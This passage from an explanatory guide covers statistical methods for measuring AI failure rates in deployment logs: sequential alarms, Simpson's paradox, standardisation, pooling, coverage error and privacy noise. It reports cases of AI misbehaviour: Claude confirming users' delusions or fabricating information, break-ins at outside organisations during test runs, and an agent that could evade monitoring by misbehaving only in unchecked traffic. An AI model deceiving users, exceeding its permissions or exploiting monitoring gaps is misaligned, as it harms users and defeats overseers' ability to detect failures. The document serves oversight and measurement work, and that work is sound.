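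Cumulative rates also react slowly to change. If the rate doubles after 100 days, the average is only 9% higher ten days later. A sequential test for a specific increase reacts faster. Suppose a developer samples 100,000 transcripts a day, expects ten failures and wants to detect a rise to 15. The developer keeps a running value that starts at 1, multiplies it each day by e⁻⁵ × 1.5^K, where K is that day's number of failures, and raises an alarm if it reaches 20. The daily factor is 0.39 for 10 failures, 2.95 for 15 and 22 for 20. If daily counts are independent and follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of at most ten, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most 5%. At 15 failures a day, the value typically reaches 20 in about three days. One account with 60 failures in a day would also set off the alarm immediately, so counting affected users is safer.

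After a long quiet period, the test's value can be so low that it takes weeks to recover. To prevent this, the developer can reset the value to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The test will then eventually give a false alarm, but the average wait is at least as many days as the threshold, so a threshold of 365 gives at least a year on average. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) gives the same kind of guarantee for monthly checks of models that predict loan defaults. At α = 0.05, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 months.

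Model updates complicate long-running tests. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026), which covers language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, notes that a threshold calibrated for one model gives no guarantee for its replacement. The paper's alarm therefore tests whether every deployed version stays within its own permitted error rate. The developer has to set the version, the threshold and the bet before the next question arrives.

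### Many categories and subgroups

A dashboard that tracks 20 failure categories in 50 countries makes 1,000 comparisons. At the 5% level, about 50 of them will show a significant change even if nothing has changed. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, adjusts for every comparison the analyst ran, not just those they chose to report. It offers Holm's method, which limits the chance of any false finding, and the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of findings that are false.

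To apply the Benjamini-Hochberg method at 10%, the analyst sorts the 1,000 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank × 0.1/1,000, and reports it and all those before it. Suppose the five smallest are 0.00001, 0.00008, 0.00025, 0.0006 and 0.003. Their limits are 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.0005, so the analyst reports only the first three, provided no later p-value meets its limit. Under Holm's method at 5%, the limit is 0.00005 for the smallest p-value and only slightly higher for the next, so the analyst reports only the first.

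Benjamini-Hochberg is more useful for deciding which changes to investigate, while Holm is safer for a public claim that a particular group faces more failures. The standard guarantee for Benjamini-Hochberg requires the tests to be independent or to have a certain kind of positive dependence, and overlapping subgroups may not meet that requirement. A version that allows any dependence between tests is about 7.5 times stricter with 1,000 tests.

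Neither correction accounts for repeating the whole analysis every day. If nothing has changed, any finding is false, so a 10% limit on false findings allows a false alarm on up to 10% of days, or about three a month. The p-values must also be based on standard errors that allow for clusters. Otherwise a single busy account can produce a p-value in its own country and category small enough to survive either correction.

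## How can combining groups hide or reverse a change in safety?

A failure rate for a whole log combines kinds of use with very different risks. People ask a chatbot to fix code, plan a holiday or advise them on a divorce, and the shares of these requests, called the traffic mix, change from month to month. When the mix changes, the overall failure rate can change even if the system fails as often as before on every kind of request. The overall rate can also fall while the system fails more often on every kind.

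### Within-group changes and mix changes

If group g makes up a share w_g of the transcripts and fails at the rate r_g, the overall failure rate is

R = Σ w_g·r_g.

The table shows an invented log with two groups, before and after the release of a new model.

| Group | Share before | Share after | Failures per 10,000 before | Failures per 10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 80% | 2 | 3 |
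| Personal advice | 50% | 20% | 40 | 50 |
| Whole log | 100% | 100% | 21 | 12.4 |

Failures became more common in both groups, but the overall rate fell by 41% because traffic moved towards coding, where failures are rare. If traffic had stayed evenly split between the two groups, the overall rate would have risen to 26.5 per 10,000.

A formula that the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published in 1955 splits the change into two parts:

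ΔR = Σ w̄_g·Δr_g + Σ r̄_g·Δw_g.

Here Δ means the change, and a bar means the average of the values before and after. The within-group part is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 10, or +4.15. The mix part is 2.5 × 0.3 − 45 × 0.3, or −12.75. Their sum is the actual change of −8.6 per 10,000.

Using the averages is a compromise between two other methods. Measuring the within-group part at the old mix gives +5.5 and leaves −14.1 for the change in mix. Measuring it at the new mix gives +2.8 and leaves −11.4. All three splits are correct, so anyone who publishes one needs to state which method they used.

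The formula can mislead about a single group's contribution. Coding's growth appears to add 0.75 (2.5 × 0.3) to the overall rate, although coding is much safer than average. The analyst can avoid this by subtracting the average overall rate (16.7) from each group's rate before multiplying. The mix part is still −12.75, but coding now contributes −4.26 and personal advice −8.49.

### Reversals in real logs

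Simpson's paradox occurs when a trend appears in several groups but disappears or reverses in the combined data. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) attributes it to a confounding variable, which influences both quantities being compared. In the invented log, the confounder is the kind of request, because it differs between the two periods and strongly affects the chance of failure.

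In a well-known case, a university's graduate programs admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants. Much of the gap arose because women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. *Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) describes this case and reports several reversals in data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. It also notes that researchers don't routinely test for Simpson's paradox.

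Combining groups can reverse a trend even in very large logs. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, analysed 1.17 billion Reddit comments and found that the average comment became 14% shorter between 2008 and 2014. But when they grouped users by the year of their first post, comments within the groups had become longer over time, by 16% among users who joined in 2008 and by 10% among those who joined in 2011. The overall average fell because newer users wrote shorter comments from the start, and there were far more of them. A manager who looked only at that average might have launched a campaign to make people write more, although existing users were already doing so.

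A trend can also arise because some users leave. Barbosa and colleagues found that average posting on Reddit rose with time on the site as less active users left, and that the long-term users had been more active from the beginning. *Computational Social Scientist Beware* (2017) describes the same problem in data on how long people look at each item during a session. Fast viewers tend to stop early, so the average viewing time rises as the session goes on even if nobody slows down.

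The same effect can distort failure rates by turn number. Suppose 90% of conversations end after five turns and have 1 failure per 10,000 turns, while the other 10% continue for longer and have 10 per 10,000 throughout. The rate is 1.9 per 10,000 in the first five turns and 10 per 10,000 after that. No conversation became riskier as it went on, but the combined rate rose about fivefold because only the riskier conversations continued past turn five. An analyst can check whether risk rises within conversations by comparing early and late turns of the same long conversations.

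### Direct standardisation

Direct standardisation applies one fixed traffic mix to every period. The analyst chooses a reference share s_g for each group and calculates Σ s_g·r_g for each period, where r_g is the group's failure rate in that period. With the old mix as the reference, the rate in the invented log rises from 21 to 26.5. With the new mix, it rises from 9.6 to 12.4. The two mixes give very different rates but similar relative increases, 26% and 29%.

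If failure rates move in opposite directions in different groups, whether safety seems to improve can depend on the reference mix. Suppose coding failures rise from 2 to 4 per 10,000 and advice failures fall from 40 to 36 per 10,000. With equal shares of coding and advice, the standardised rate falls from 21 to 20, but with 80% coding it rises from 9.6 to 10.4. The right mix cannot be calculated, so a developer should publish the group rates as well.

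Standardisation can also make the estimate less precise. If personal advice shrank to 1% of the log, a sample of 100,000 transcripts would contain only about five advice failures. Using the old 50% share would give this very uncertain failure rate a large weight, and the standardised rate would have a relative standard error of about 42%. If a kind of use is new, it has no earlier failure rate, and the analyst has to report it separately.

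The groups must also be defined the same way in both periods. Suppose an updated topic classifier moves some borderline transcripts from personal advice to coding. These transcripts make up 10% of the log and have 20 failures per 10,000, so they are safer than the average advice transcript and riskier than the average coding one. Moving them raises the advice rate from 40 to 45 and the coding rate from 2 to 5. The standardised rate rises from 21 to 25, even though the transcripts and their overall rate of 21 have not changed. Classifying both periods with the same version of the classifier prevents this.

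### When the unadjusted rate is the right one

The unadjusted rate measures the risk in the traffic the system actually received, so it is the right rate for estimating total harm or deciding how many people a safety team needs. Total harm also depends on the volume of traffic. If the invented log grew from 10 million to 20 million transcripts a day, the number of failures would rise from 21,000 to 24,800, even though the overall rate fell by 41%. Advice failures would stay at 20,000, and coding failures would rise from 1,000 to 4,800.

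Adjusting for a variable can give the wrong answer if the new model itself changed that variable. Suppose both the old and new models have 5 failures per 10,000 short conversations and 50 per 10,000 long ones. The new model ends every answer with a follow-up question, which raises the share of long conversations from 20% to 40% and the overall failure rate from 14 to 23 per 10,000. Standardising by length would show no change, even though the new model's behaviour caused the extra failures.

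*The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* notes that resolving the paradox requires getting the causal relations right, and uses a comparison of two kidney stone treatments as an example. The size of a stone affects both the doctor's choice of treatment and the chance of success, but the treatment can't affect the stone's initial size, so it is appropriate to compare patients with stones of similar size. For a chatbot, the equivalent of stone size would be a characteristic fixed before the model responds, such as the user's country or the topic of the first message.

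A new model can change even the first messages people send, for example by attracting more programmers. An analyst should hold the mix of requests fixed to find out whether the new model handles the same requests more safely, but should include the programmers it attracted to find out how the release affected total harm. Randomly assigning users to the old or new model during the same weeks gives both models a similar mix at the start, so any later difference in what people ask is probably an effect of the model.

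### Anthropic's disempowerment study

A large study of Claude shows how strongly an overall rate can depend on the mix of conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 on the consumer service Claude.ai. They looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead users to false beliefs (reality distortion), value judgements that aren't their own (value judgement distortion) or actions that conflict with their values (action distortion). They rated each of the three as none, mild, moderate or severe, and also rated conditions that might increase the risk, such as the user's vulnerability.

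A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened the sample and kept 110,233 conversations, or 7.35%. It removed purely technical conversations and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the conversations it kept. In a separate check, the screen discarded about 12% of the conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential.

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe types, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. It covers cases such as Claude confirming a user's delusions or providing fabricated information. Severe value judgement and action distortion potential were rarer, but each appeared in more than 0.01% of conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

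With 1,140 cases, sampling error is only about 6% either way, so grader error is a bigger concern. Sharma and colleagues compared Opus with a human labeller on 50 conversations, each rated on seven scales. The ratings matched exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%. One-level errors matter a great deal for a severe rate because they can turn moderate cases into severe ones. About 7,200 conversations were rated as having moderate or severe reality distortion potential, so roughly 6,000 were rated moderate. If the number wrongly rated severe equalled 5% of those 6,000, they would account for about 300 of the 1,140 severe cases. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as high-precision estimates.

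The risk was concentrated in personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with about 5% in society and culture and in healthcare and wellness. In software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic, the rate was below 1%. An overall rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who asks Claude about a relationship.

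Sharma and colleagues also applied their rates to a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. About 76,000 of these would have severe reality distortion potential, and 300,000 would involve severely vulnerable users. These estimates assume that the chatbot has the same traffic mix as Claude.ai, and that its users and models produce the same rates. If none of the severe reality distortion occurred in software conversations, a chatbot with 10% software traffic instead of 40%, and the other topics in the same proportions, would have about 114,000 conversations a day with severe reality distortion potential. The difference would be smaller if some of the severe cases did involve software, but the 76,000 figure still wouldn't apply to every chatbot of that size.

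### Could the mix explain the rise over time?

The study also reports that disempowerment potential increased between late 2024 and late 2025. The random sample covers only one week, and Anthropic keeps ordinary Claude.ai conversations for a limited time, so the researchers measured this trend in 563,612 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between October 2024 and November 2025. Users chose which interactions to rate, and they may be more likely to rate very good or very bad answers.

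The rates in this feedback data rose throughout the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. At the same time, software development's share of the rated interactions declined, while the six domains with the highest disempowerment rates all became more common. The rates within those domains also rose, so the shift in topics can explain only part of the increase.

The mix could still have changed within each topic. Sharma and colleagues suggest that as Claude became more capable, fewer people may have given a thumbs down for simple failures, so conversations about personal problems would make up a larger share of ratings. The share of positive ratings rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. If only the number of negative ratings had changed, the total number of ratings would have fallen by about 10%, and the share of every unaffected kind of conversation would have grown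 by about 11%. That is probably too little to explain a sharp increase. The timing doesn't fit well either, because three-quarters of the rise in positive ratings had happened by April 2025.

The feedback data can't separate several other possible explanations. The people who give feedback may have become more vulnerable as a group, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The sharp increase came soon after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it developed over several months. A new model can also change who uses the service and what they talk about, so adjusting for the type of user might remove part of the model's effect.

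Adding the December sample to the end of the feedback series would also be a mistake. By November 2025, about 4% of rated interactions showed moderate user vulnerability. In the December sample, about 2.1% of conversations showed moderate or severe vulnerability. A chart that joined the two would show vulnerability falling by about half within weeks, but the main difference may be that the December conversations were a random sample.

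### Variation during one model's deployment

A difference in failure rate between two models may be no larger than the variation while one model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared how much OpenAI's weekly failure rates varied during a single deployment with how much they changed between successive models, measuring both as the ratio of the higher rate to the lower. The median ratio was larger within a deployment than between adjacent deployments, but above the 75th percentile, the ratios were larger between deployments.

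This doesn't prove that the traffic mix was responsible, because OpenAI also updated the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message) and made other adjustments during the deployments. Williams and colleagues list these changes as confounders. They left out weeks with less than half the median number of samples and excluded GPT-5.4 because its data didn't cover a comparable part of its deployment.

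Sampling noise probably also accounts for some of the variation. The sample for GPT-5.2 contained about 200,000 conversations over seven and a half weeks, or about 27,000 a week. If the weekly rates come from this sample, half of the 20 failure categories had no more than about four flagged turns in an average week. When four are expected, chance alone could easily produce two in one week and six in another, which would look like a threefold change in the failure rate. Whole-deployment samples are much larger, so random variation affects them less.

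This variation makes it risky to compare one week before a release with one week after it. The developer should compare the change after the release with the usual differences between weeks under the old model. Recording the system prompt version for every transcript also lets the developer separate a change in instructions from a change in the model.

### Heavy users, severity and short spikes

One heavy user can change the overall failure rate without affecting anyone else's safety. Suppose a million transcripts contain 200 failures, and an automated client then adds another million harmless ones. The rate falls from 2 to 1 per 10,000, but the other users face the same risk as before. Reporting the largest accounts separately shows when this has happened.

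An apparent heavy user may also be an artefact of the log. Barbosa and colleagues excluded one Reddit author, "[deleted]", who appeared to have written millions of comments. Reddit attached that label to activity from many deleted accounts. A deployment log could have the same problem if it gives all users without an account the same ID.

Merging severity levels can hide a shift towards worse failures. If mild failures fall from 90 to 50 a week while severe ones rise from 10 to 20, the total falls by 30% although severe failures have doubled. In the disempowerment study, the choice of level changed which type was most common. Action distortion potential was the rarest of the three types at the severe level, but the most common when Sharma and colleagues combined moderate and severe cases, with 13,172 conversations compared with 7,883 for value judgement distortion and 7,200 for reality distortion.

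A developer could give each severity level a weight and publish a single score, but the result would depend on the weights. In the example where failures fall from 100 to 70, the score falls from 110 to 90 if a severe failure counts as two mild ones, but rises from 190 to 250 if it counts as ten. Reporting a separate rate for each level avoids this problem.

Long time windows can hide a short spike in failures. Suppose a system normally has 10 failures per 100,000 transcripts, but a faulty update raises this to 400 for six hours. If traffic is constant, the rate is about 108 per 100,000 for that day, 24 for the week, and 13 for a 30-day month. A monthly report would show an increase of about a third, even though failures were 40 times as common as usual for six hours.

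Hourly rates would reveal the spike, but they are very noisy when failures are rare. A developer who labels 100,000 transcripts a day would normally find a failure in only about one hour out of three. But during the six-hour spike, the same sample would contain about 100 failures instead of two or three. Short windows are therefore useful for detecting large spikes, even if they are too short to measure the normal rate.

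### Small groups and partial pooling

Splitting a log into smaller groups reveals differences that the overall rate hides, but it also creates false ones. Suppose every country has the same true rate of 10 failures per 10,000 transcripts. A country with 1,000 labelled transcripts will have one failure on average. About 37% of such countries will have none, and 8% will have three or more, an observed rate of at least 30 per 10,000. Countries with few labelled transcripts will therefore fill both the safest and the most dangerous places in a ranking.

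OpenAI's failure categories are similarly unstable. Williams and colleagues compared nine categories of disallowed content across models, and extremism was the rarest for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also had the largest relative change at each of the three model updates, including an 18-fold rise from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1. Some of these changes may be real, but rare categories will often have the largest relative changes by chance alone.

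Partial pooling reduces the noise by moving each group's rate towards the overall rate. The movement is large for groups with little data and small for groups with a lot. A simple version estimates the rate of group g as

(K_g + m·R)/(N_g + m),

where K_g is its number of failures, N_g its number of transcripts and R the overall rate. The formula in effect adds m transcripts with an average failure rate to every group.

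The value of m depends on how much the true rates differ. If their standard deviation is τ, a common choice is m = R/τ². Analysts can estimate τ² by taking the variance of the observed group rates and subtracting the variance expected from sampling error. If the overall rate R is 10 per 10,000 and τ is 5 per 10,000, m is 4,000.

| Failures | Transcripts | Raw rate per 10,000 | Partially pooled rate per 10,000 |
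|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 30 | 14 |
| 300 | 100,000 | 30 | 29.2 |

The two countries with a raw rate of 30 per 10,000 now have very different estimates, because 300 failures are much stronger evidence than three. If the assumptions about the true rates hold, the typical error for a country with 1,000 transcripts falls from 10 to about 4.5 per 10,000.

Partial pooling biases the estimates for unusual groups toward the average. If a small country has a true rate of 50 failures per 10,000 transcripts, a sample of 1,000 will contain five failures on average, and the partially pooled estimate will average 18 per 10,000. This understates the risk by almost two-thirds, which is especially harmful if the model fails more often in that country's language. Pooling only similar groups, such as countries that share a language, can reduce the bias. Partially pooled rates also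 don't generally add up to the total number of failures, so analysts should use the raw counts to calculate totals and to separate changes within groups from changes in the mix of groups.

A developer can rank groups by partially pooled rates and still check each group's raw count for signs of danger. Among groups with an average rate and one expected failure, only about 0.4% would have five or more by chance. Across 100 such small countries, there is still a 31% chance of at least one false signal. The developer should therefore label a fresh sample of transcripts from a country with a high count before deciding whether the model is less safe there.

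## What if some conversations are missing from the logs?

Coverage error is the difference between the failure rate in the conversations a developer can analyse and the rate in all real usage. It is zero if the missing conversations fail as often as the retained ones.

### Why conversations are missing

Some conversations are never logged or are soon deleted. Business customers can sign zero-retention contracts, under which the developer doesn't keep their prompts and responses, and users can delete their chats. Other conversations are stored but can't be analysed because the user has opted out. Developers also leave out whole products, logging software fails, and a search can miss part of an archive.

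Williams and colleagues list the traffic they left out of their study of ChatGPT. The right-hand column of the table is conjecture, and readers cannot confirm or refute it from the rates in the study.

| Traffic left out | Why its failure rate might differ |
|---|---|
| Users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models | They may have more sensitive conversations, or simply be more careful |
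| Temporary Chats, which don't appear in a user's history | People may choose them for requests they want no record of |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Most requests are probably ordinary office work |
| API traffic, from software that outside developers build on the models | Developers write their own instructions, and many clients are automated |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | Long runs with many tool calls can fail in ways that a chat can't |
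| OpenAI's employees | Some of them test the system's limits on purpose |
| Conversations with files attached | The model can misreport a document or follow instructions hidden in it |

Leaving out ChatGPT Enterprise makes the measured rate too high if office work is safer than average, while leaving out Temporary Chats makes it too low if people use them for riskier requests. OpenAI could add file attachments more easily than the chats of users who opted out. It left out attachments because of technical limitations in its processing pipeline, which engineers can fix, but it needs users' permission to analyse opted-out chats.

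The study's rate of 13.7 violent responses per 100,000 turns has coverage error only when a reader applies it to everything that OpenAI's models write, rather than to the filtered traffic alone.

How long a developer keeps conversations also limits what it can measure later. Anthropic's disempowerment study therefore had to use conversations that users had rated to measure its trend over a year. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had finished an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards.

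### Meng's identity

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the error of a non-random sample. For each conversation, let Y be 1 if it is a failure and 0 otherwise, and let R be 1 if the log retains it and 0 otherwise. The share retained is f and the true failure rate is p. Writing E for the average over all conversations, the measured rate p̂ is E(RY)/f. The covariance of R and Y is E(RY) − f·p, so

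p̂ − p = E(RY)/f − p = Cov(R, Y)/f.

A covariance equals the correlation ρ multiplied by the two standard deviations, which are √(f(1 − f)) for R and σ = √(p(1 − p)) for Y. Substituting these gives Meng's identity:

p̂ − p = ρ · √((1 − f)/f) · σ.

The identity holds exactly, no matter why conversations are missing. The error depends on the correlation between retention and failure, the share of conversations that are missing, and the variability of the outcome, but not separately on the number of conversations.

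Suppose a developer retains half of all conversations. The retained half has 1 failure per 10,000 conversations and the missing half has 3, so the true rate is 2 per 10,000 but the measured rate is 1 per 10,000. The error is −0.0001, σ is 0.0141 and the middle factor is 1, so the correlation is about −0.007.

Failures are so rare that the correlation would be only −0.014 even if all of them were in the missing half. So a correlation that small can matter here, although it would usually seem negligible.

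A simple random sample of m conversations has a mean squared error of σ²/m. Setting this equal to the squared error in Meng's identity gives

m = f/((1 − f)·ρ²),

which is 20,000 here. A billion retained conversations are therefore worth no more than a random sample of 20,000, which would contain about four failures. The usual 95% interval from the billion conversations would run from 0.994 to 1.006 per 10,000, nowhere near the true rate of 2.

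Using survey data on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between responding to a survey and reporting support for Donald Trump. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, are only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

If the logs retain a fraction f of conversations and the missing ones fail k times as often as the retained ones, the true failure rate is the measured rate multiplied by f + (1 − f)·k. With half of the conversations missing, the true rate is twice the measured rate when k is 3. With only 1% missing, k would have to be 101 to produce the same error. This could happen if the missing 1% comes from a product with weaker safeguards.

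### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumption about the missing conversations, the true failure rate can be anywhere from f·p̂, if none of them are failures, to f·p̂ + (1 − f), if all of them are. In the example, the range is 0.005% to 50.005%.

The lower bound is informative because the failures the developer has already found count regardless of what the missing conversations contain. The upper bound is nearly useless when failures are rare. If just 0.1% of conversations were missing, a measured rate of 1 per 10,000 would have an upper bound of about 11 per 10,000. The upper bound stays below twice the measured rate only if at most about one conversation in 10,000 is missing.

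It is more useful to calculate how different the missing conversations would have to be to make a claim false. Suppose the developer claims that fewer than 5 conversations in 10,000 are failures. If half of the conversations are missing and the measured rate is 1 per 10,000, the claim is false only if the missing ones fail at least nine times as often. That ratio is large but plausible. In Anthropic's disempowerment study, the rate for conversations about relationships was more than eight times the rate for software development. The developer would have to argue that the missing half isn't so different, based on the kinds of customers and products involved.

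### Reweighting the retained conversations

Developers often know something about conversations they can't read. For example, billing records may show how many requests came from each product and country. An analyst can use these totals to weight the retained conversations so that each group counts in proportion to its share of all traffic. The arithmetic is the same as in standardising to a known traffic mix.

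The next table divides the example by type of use.

| Use | Share of all traffic | Share of retained log | Failures per 10,000, retained | Failures per 10,000, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 60% | 90% | 0.8 | 3 |
| Business | 40% | 10% | 2.8 | 3 |

The unweighted rate is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 2.8, or 1.0 per 10,000. Weighting each group by its share of all traffic gives 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 2.8, or 1.6. Reweighting removes 60% of the error because business conversations are riskier and the log contains too few of them. It can't remove the rest, which comes mainly from personal users' missing chats, which fail almost four times as often as their retained ones.

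Reweighting gives the right answer if retained and missing conversations within each group fail at the same rate. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Nobody can test it with the retained log, since that would require labels for the missing conversations. Narrower groups can make it more plausible, but not if people choose a temporary chat because of what they are about to ask. Reweighting is impossible for a group with no retained conversations, such as customers with zero-retention contracts.

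The only real check is to label some of the missing conversations. A developer could ask a random sample of users who opted out for permission to do this, although those who agree may also be unusual. Where contracts allow it, the developer could grade a random sample of conversations before deleting them and keep only the counts. In the example, 320,000 random conversations from the missing half would contain about 96 failures, enough to estimate that half's failure rate to within 20%. The overall estimate would then be 2.0 per 10,000, plus or minus 0.3. Without that sample, adding another billion conversations from the retained half would leave the estimate at 1.0 per 10,000.

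Changes in coverage can also create false trends. Suppose the developer changes its default privacy setting, and a random third of the missing half enters the log. The measured rate rises from 1.0 to 1.5 per 10,000, even though neither the system nor its users have changed. To measure the trend, the analyst should compare only the kinds of users and products that were logged both before and after the change.

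### Records that a developer chose not to check

A log can omit most conversations without any coverage error if its sampling rates are known. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a description of how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of Claude, and this description shows where that stops being true. One monitor reads 25% of the prompts and responses in which common coding agents might take an impactful action. Anthropic also checks 0.2% of other internal API traffic that shows signs of tool use. If these were the only checks, counting each failure found in the 25% sample as four and each one found in the 0.2% sample as 500 would give an unbiased total.

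Anthropic adds 0.02% of all traffic, but not consistently, so an analyst can't be sure how to weight it. It also excludes some non-coding use, and weighting can't correct for traffic that had no chance of being selected. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could, in principle, predict some of the gaps. An agent that misbehaved only where nobody was checking would have a measured failure rate of zero. Monitoring a small random share of all traffic would close this gap.

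### Flags that Anthropic didn't record

According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, about 50,000 people produced the 133 million contractor exchanges between May 2025 and April 2026, on platforms where contractors talk to the models and rate their answers. The internal-use setting that switched off the filters against biological weapons also stopped the system from recording the filters' flags, so nobody could find the affected conversations without going back to the raw transcripts. The episode is in section 4.5.8.2.2 of the 186-page report, according to thezvi.

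Missing flags make a failure rate look too low, because a chat whose flag wasn't recorded looks the same as a clean one. Suppose a filter should flag 10 chats per million, but half of the chats come through a platform that doesn't record flags. Dividing the recorded flags by all chats gives 5 per million. The developer can prevent this by storing whether the filter ran on each transcript, as well as what it found. Transcripts without a result then count as unchecked, and the analyst can leave them out of the denominator or grade them later.

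Anthropic could check these chats later because it still had the text. If the contractors' chats had been under a zero-retention contract, Anthropic could never have recovered the missing flags.

Recording whether a filter ran wouldn't have been enough if nobody looked at these platforms. Anthropic now says its February Risk Report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It also concludes that the discovery makes other, similar problems more likely. An inventory of every system that can call a model would help find them.

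### A search that missed some transcripts

Even if every transcript is stored, an analyst still needs a complete list of the relevant ones. Anthropic (2026) explains that its July review of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three break-ins at outside organisations, left out some relevant runs. These were test runs, so an analyst can't use them to estimate how often Claude fails in deployment, but a search of deployment logs can also miss relevant transcripts.

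The company had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, but the search missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The runs included the fourth incident, from January 2026.

No statistical formula applied to the 141,000 transcripts could have revealed this. Reading all of them removes sampling error but gives no information about transcripts missing from the list.

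The search that followed covered 481 million transcripts, including training environments and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or greater severity.

Finding all four known incidents is encouraging but weak evidence that the search was complete. A search with a 50% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The company also knew what these four looked like, so unknown incidents may have been harder to catch.

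A better check compares the list with records that a different system produced. For example, the number of transcripts from each customer should match billing records, and every test environment that sent data to the internet should have its transcripts on the list. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office asks whether anyone collected network logs from the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Such logs could have revealed the missing set without an AI agent's search.

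### Minimum group sizes

Developers also remove information to protect users. A common rule is to publish a count only if it covers a minimum number of people. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes such a rule in Anthropic Insights, a tool that groups similar conversations into clusters and gives researchers only a description and a count for each. The tool drops clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts, and merges some small clusters with others.

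Rare failures are the most likely to be missing from published counts. Suppose a log contains 1,000 failures, with 100 in each of five countries and ten in each of 50 others. If countries with fewer than 20 failures are left out, the published counts add up to 500. A rule that requires a minimum number of accounts can hide far more failures, because a single attacker could cause thousands from one account.

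A minimum can also make published figures too high. If a category averages 20 failures a month and the minimum is 20, the count falls below the minimum by chance in about 47% of months. The published months average 23.4 failures, so a reader who averages only those months gets a rate 17% too high.

An analyst should therefore treat a suppressed count as a range from zero to one below the minimum, not as zero. Publishing the overall total lets readers calculate the overall rate correctly, but may also let them work out a suppressed count by subtraction. Anthropic gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% of users show low frustration and 29% medium, so the one remaining user must have shown high frustration. Anthropic doesn't consider this a privacy harm unless it reveals something about an identifiable person or organisation.

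### Differential privacy

Differential privacy protects users by adding random noise to published results. Adding or removing one user can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller value of the parameter ε gives stronger protection. For a count, one standard method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with standard deviation √2·c/ε, where c is the most that one user can add to the count.

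Suppose a log of a million transcripts has 100 failures, each from a different user, so c can be 1. Sampling error has a standard deviation of 10 failures. Setting ε to 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of only 1.4, but setting it to 0.1 adds noise with a standard deviation of 14, which raises the total standard error from 10 to 17.

The noise has the same standard deviation for every count, about 14 when ε is 0.1. That is 0.14% of a count of 10,000 but almost five times a count of 3, so national totals can be accurate while the counts for small groups are mostly noise.

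Analysts can allow for this noise because they know its distribution, and it averages to zero. It causes bias only if the publisher replaces negative counts with zero. With an ε of 0.1, each group without failures would then be reported as having five on average, so 1,000 such groups would add about 5,000 nonexistent failures to the total.

Heavy users are harder to protect. In the earlier example, one account produced 60 of the 100 failures. With an ε of 1, hiding whether that account exists requires a c of 60 and noise with a standard deviation of 85. If the publisher instead counts at most five failures per user, the standard deviation falls to 7, but only 45 of the 100 failures remain in the count.

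### What outside researchers can obtain

In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave three outside groups access to Anthropic Insights: a language technology laboratory at Stanford, a laboratory at Oxford that studies human information processing, and METR. The researchers chose the questions, and Claude answered them for each conversation in a sample, without anyone outside Anthropic seeing the conversations. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 Claude.ai conversations, and METR received results from about 250,000 conversations with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The samples date from April and May 2026.

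The samples also exclude data from API customers and from Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans, and the Claude Code sample includes only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models.

Anthropic also reviewed the clusters, and redacted or removed those containing 4.28% of the conversations for Stanford, 3.85% for Oxford and 2.96% for METR. It shared most descriptions of misuse, but redacted those that explained how users had got around its safeguards. Conversations in which someone gets around a safeguard are particularly likely to be failures, so redaction and failure are probably correlated. At 428 conversations per 10,000, the clusters withheld from Stanford could contain far more failures than most rates in this field imply.

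The size of a cluster is a poor estimate of a failure rate, even without redactions. Anthropic warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and that the descriptions tend to overstate safety problems. If Claude is asked what it did wrong in each conversation and can't answer "nothing", it will find a fault in every one. Each conversation also belongs to only one cluster, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, so a brief failure in a long chat about something else may not appear. In an earlier check, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly fit their cluster, but the check tested only descriptions of topics, not judgements about the model's behaviour.

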